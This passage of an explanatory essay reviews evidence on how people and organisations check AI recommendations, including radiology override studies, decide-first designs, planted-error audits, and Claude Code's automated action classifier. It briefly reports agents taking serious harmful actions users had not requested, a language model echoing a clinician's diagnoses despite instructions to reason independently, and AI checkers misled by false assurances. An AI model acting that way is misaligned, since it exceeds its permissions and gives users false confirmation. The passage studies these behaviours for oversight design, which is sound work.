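People compare less well with AI in some other tasks. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* compares an AI with doctors of differing experience in Singapore. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* covers radiologists who could use or ignore a fracture-detection AI. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested seven radiologists on X-rays of children with brittle bones.

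| Task | Who disagreed with the AI | How often the humans were right |
|---|---|---|
| Lung clots | Radiologists | 89% |
| Fractures in children with brittle bones | At least five of the seven radiologists | 88% |
| Fractures after injuries | Radiologists | 47% |
| Mammograms | Consultants | 45% |
| Mammograms | Junior doctors | 33% |

Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study increased misconduct through their overrides, so they would belong near the bottom of this table. But even the junior doctors were right in a third of their disagreements with the AI. Following it every time would have made them more accurate on average, but would have left the AI's errors in those cases uncorrected. An organisation with time to get another opinion on disputed cases may be able to keep the correct disagreements and avoid many of the mistaken ones.

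The percentages also depend on who decides which answer is correct. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, one specialist reviewed 546 scans on which an AI differed from the original report, and agreed with the report on all but two. The AI may have performed poorly, or the specialist may have shared the habits of the colleagues who wrote the reports.

### Deciding before the machine's answer appears

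In a decide-first procedure, reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's, as participants do in the standard experiment. Researchers call this a form of "cognitive forcing", a design that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think.

In an early and influential test, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, while others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

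When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With the three forcing designs, participants chose the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time and the right one 27% of the time. People working without AI got 49% of the same meals right, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost when the suggestion was shown immediately.

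The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. Forcing also did not improve accuracy across all the meals (57% with it, 56% without). Those averages imply that forcing lowered participants' accuracy by about five percentage points on the meals the AI got right. If that loss was not due to chance, forcing would raise overall accuracy only where the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. An office that mainly wants to catch rare, serious errors might still accept that loss. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex and tended to dislike the designs that protected them best.

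Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and Chen compared two orders of work among 70 clinicians using a customised GPT-4. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant.

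That trial also revealed a problem specific to language models. When the AI went second, it often repeated the clinician's ideas, although it was told to reason independently. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that, in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second and 3% when it went first. A doctor could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation. If the AI is a language model, a procedure in which the human decides first therefore has to hide the human's answer from the AI as well.

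Organisations could also make people pause only when they seem to trust the AI too much. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a forced pause that appeared only when a participant's trust in the AI was high, and found that it reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. To do the same, an employer would need to measure each person's trust continuously, and staff might soon learn how to avoid the pause.

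Having people record their judgment before they see the AI's output preserves their independent view, even where it does not improve accuracy. It may also protect the reviewer, since mock jurors judged a radiologist less harshly when the radiologist had first read the scan alone.

### Explanations that people can check

An explanation can make people accept a machine's answer without helping them judge it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

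A note that "family history" raised the risk score gives a caseworker nothing to check. A link to the hospital report behind the score takes a minute to open and might show that the injured child lives at a different address. Lumbroso describes similar findings for language models, where explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but sources they could check helped them tell the two apart. The organisation has to build these links and keep them accurate, and they only help reviewers who have time to open them.

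### Withholding advice in some cases

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a system can also improve decisions by giving no recommendation when it is unsure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to a system that sometimes withholds advice. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. One group received AI advice every time. The other saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two.

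Among participants who rated their own financial skills highly, 38.2% took the AI's final advice when it had always advised them, and 53.3% took it when the AI had sometimes withheld advice. Among everyone else, the figures were 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that constant advice tires confident people because they keep having to reconcile it with their own judgement.

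The researchers chose at random which cases got no advice, so the experiment does not test withholding advice when the AI is unsure. The AI's advice was also always sound. If it had sometimes been wrong, the same change could have led confident people to accept more mistakes. The group that always received advice also had an extra annoyance that may have made the AI's later advice less welcome. On two decisions, the AI recommended an alternative even if the participant had already chosen an equally good option.

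### Second readers and assigned critics

A second human reader is most useful when they have seen neither the AI's answer nor the first reader's. In the study of children with brittle bones, agreement among the radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 (where 1 is perfect agreement) when they used the AI. They may have agreed more because they were all more accurate, but shared advice can also lead people to make the same mistake. When two people sign off after reading the same recommendation, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

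Breast screening gives an idea of the burden of protecting disagreement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 260,739 examinations in which radiologists had AI support. The software prompted them to reconsider 2,233 examinations. They accepted 1,077 of these prompts, which led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. A consensus group also evaluated 8,032 examinations that the AI had marked as normal, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses.

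Among women the AI had cleared, it took about 95 recalls to find each cancer, compared with fewer than three when the AI prompted the recall. If the AI had been able to veto recalls, the programme would have spared more than 1,800 women an unnecessary recall but missed 20 cancers. Whether that would be better depends on how one weighs missed cancers against unnecessary recalls.

In a group decision, a manager could assign one colleague to argue against the AI's answer, so that nobody has to volunteer an objection. This is still only a proposal for decisions made with AI. In the nearest tested design, the software supplies the counter-argument. In *Adjust for Trust*, participants relied on the AI more appropriately and decided more accurately when they saw arguments for its answer while their trust was low and against it while their trust was high. A colleague's argument is harder to ignore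 than one on a screen, but a colleague who is required to object to every case may become just as easy to ignore.

### Auditing agreement as well as disagreement

Northwell's review is a working example of an override audit with a fairly small workload. The specialists had about 700 disagreements to examine from 17 months of scans, or roughly ten a week across 19 hospitals. The review corrected individual reports, but it could not reveal mistakes that the AI and the radiologist shared. If both were wrong in just 0.5% of the scans on which they agreed, there would be about 160 such errors, twice the number of wrong overrides. Finding them requires reviewing a random sample of the scans on which they agreed.

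An audit that includes agreements could also explain changes over time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 117,063 scans for lung clots, read by 389 radiologists at another large health system. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's alarms in the first year after it arrived and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the alarms were usually right, or they may have begun to defer, and we can't tell which from the rejection rate. If specialists had read a random sample of accepted alarms each quarter, without seeing the AI's or the radiologist's answer, a growing share of false alarms would have pointed to deference.

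Later outcomes are not always a good substitute for that reading. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot against the AI's all-clear. In 54% of those new scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

Measures of attention are also easy to misread. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's alerts. Radiologists who did this for 8% of alerts accepted 81% of the AI's alarms, as did those who did it for 45%, while those in between accepted 91%. Some radiologists probably disagreed because they ignored the tool, and others because they examined its alarms closely. Managers can use very short review times to choose which files to check, but a minimum time per case would mostly lead staff to leave files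 open on their screens.

When the machine is usually right, planting errors is a faster way to measure how often reviewers catch its mistakes. A manager replaces the machine's answer in a few cases with one known to be wrong, records whether the reviewer notices, and corrects the case before it takes effect. In an office where the machine makes one error in every 33 cases, adding one planted error per 33 doubles the number for staff to find. Researchers often plant errors to measure vigilance, but the experiments described here do not test whether routine planting improves it. Small samples also give only a rough estimate of an individual's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 15 of 30 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be between about 32% and 68%.

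These audits could be more informative if staff gave reasons for accepting a recommendation, which the Home Office does not ask its immigration staff to do. Lumbroso proposes recording, for every important decision, what would have reversed it, in a form someone else can test. For example, instead of just "Agrees with the assessment", the decision-maker would write "I would have closed the file if the father had moved out", because an auditor can check whether he had.

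This too is only a proposal. Lumbroso supports it with examples from software projects and does not present them as controlled evidence. If it added a minute to each of 200 files, the total would be more than three hours. To justify the extra time, Lumbroso relies mainly on Virginia's sentencing system, where judges used their discretion in racially patterned ways even when risk scores were identical. The state did not require judges to give reasons that an outsider could assess, so researchers found the pattern only by analysing many cases together.

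### Letting a machine check routine approvals

The strongest evidence for having a machine do the checking comes from software development. Anthropic's Claude Code is an AI agent that writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a separate automated check reviews each action instead, allowing those it classifies as safe and blocking those it classifies as risky.

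Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

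| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Keeping the testers as a second check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also became less attentive with repetition, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

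This is strong evidence against relying on a person to approve a long stream of similar, mostly harmless requests. It is less complete as a comparison of the two methods, because the announcement leaves out how many safe commands auto mode would have blocked in the trial. A check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the product.

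The company's analysis of real sessions found a similar pattern. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the flagged sessions were not a random sample.

None of this shows that a machine should settle contested judgements. The trial's commands were clearly dangerous, so responses could be checked against a right answer. Whether to close a family's file depends partly on how much risk justifies continued supervision, and a second machine would only add another judgement about that. People also seem more willing to disagree when the question is larger. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans it proposes. Many of those rejections may reflect the user's preferences more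 than any error in the plan, but a person should bring those preferences to a contested judgement. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to systems a business depends on.

Automated checkers can also rely too much on other tools' output. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in code using another program's notes, some of which were false. False assurances that a safety check existed reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models were more likely to look for the supposed problem. Instructions did not reliably prevent the errors caused by false assurances. Verifying each note separately raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but a second model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant. An organisation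 that has one AI check another should therefore make the checker verify the evidence, especially when it is reassuring.

### One file, reviewed by two people and a machine

The child protection office from the first section could combine the designs that have had some testing, although nobody has tested them together. The combination leaves out withheld advice and the assigned critic because neither has been tested directly in this kind of work.

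1. Software checks matters with a clear right answer, such as whether the records belong to this family and whether the required visits took place. It can stop the file until somebody fixes an error, but it cannot stop the file because of a risk score.
2. The caseworker reads the file and records "close", with one sentence on what would have changed that answer. The risk software cannot see this entry.
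3. The software displays "keep open", with links to the records behind its score. The caseworker may revise the answer, but the original stays on file.
4. Because the first answer differed from the software's, a second caseworker reads the file without seeing either. This happens even if the first caseworker has switched to "keep open", so giving in saves no work.
5. If both caseworkers end up at "close", the file closes without anyone else's permission. If they differ, a supervisor reads both sets of reasons and decides.
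6. When the caseworker and the software agree from the start, the decision normally takes effect. The office sends a random sample of these files to second readers too, so a reader cannot assume that a file is in dispute. If the reader disagrees, the supervisor decides.

The office also plants a wrong recommendation in about five files a month and holds those decisions until the caseworker knows about the planted error. Managers use the results to improve the software and training, and leave them out of appraisals.

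Suppose the office handles 200 files a month, and the caseworker's first answer differs from the software's in 50. Recording first answers takes two minutes per file. Second readers spend half an hour on each of the 50 disputed files and on 20 of the others. The total is about 42 hours a month, or 12 to 13 minutes per file, not counting the supervisor's time. An office without that much staff time could limit second readings to the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

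| Person | What they answer for |
|---|---|
| First caseworker | Reading the file properly and recording an honest first answer |
| Second caseworker | Giving an independent answer |
| Supervisor | The outcome when the caseworkers differ |
| Software manager | Investigating reported faults, fixing them by a set date and removing planted errors |
| Director | Choosing the software, setting staffing and targets, and publishing the audit results |

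If both caseworkers close the file and a child is later hurt, they must explain how they read the evidence, but disagreeing with the software is not itself misconduct. If they missed something because each had forty other files that day, the director is accountable for the workload. These are the office's internal rules, and a court could divide legal liability differently.
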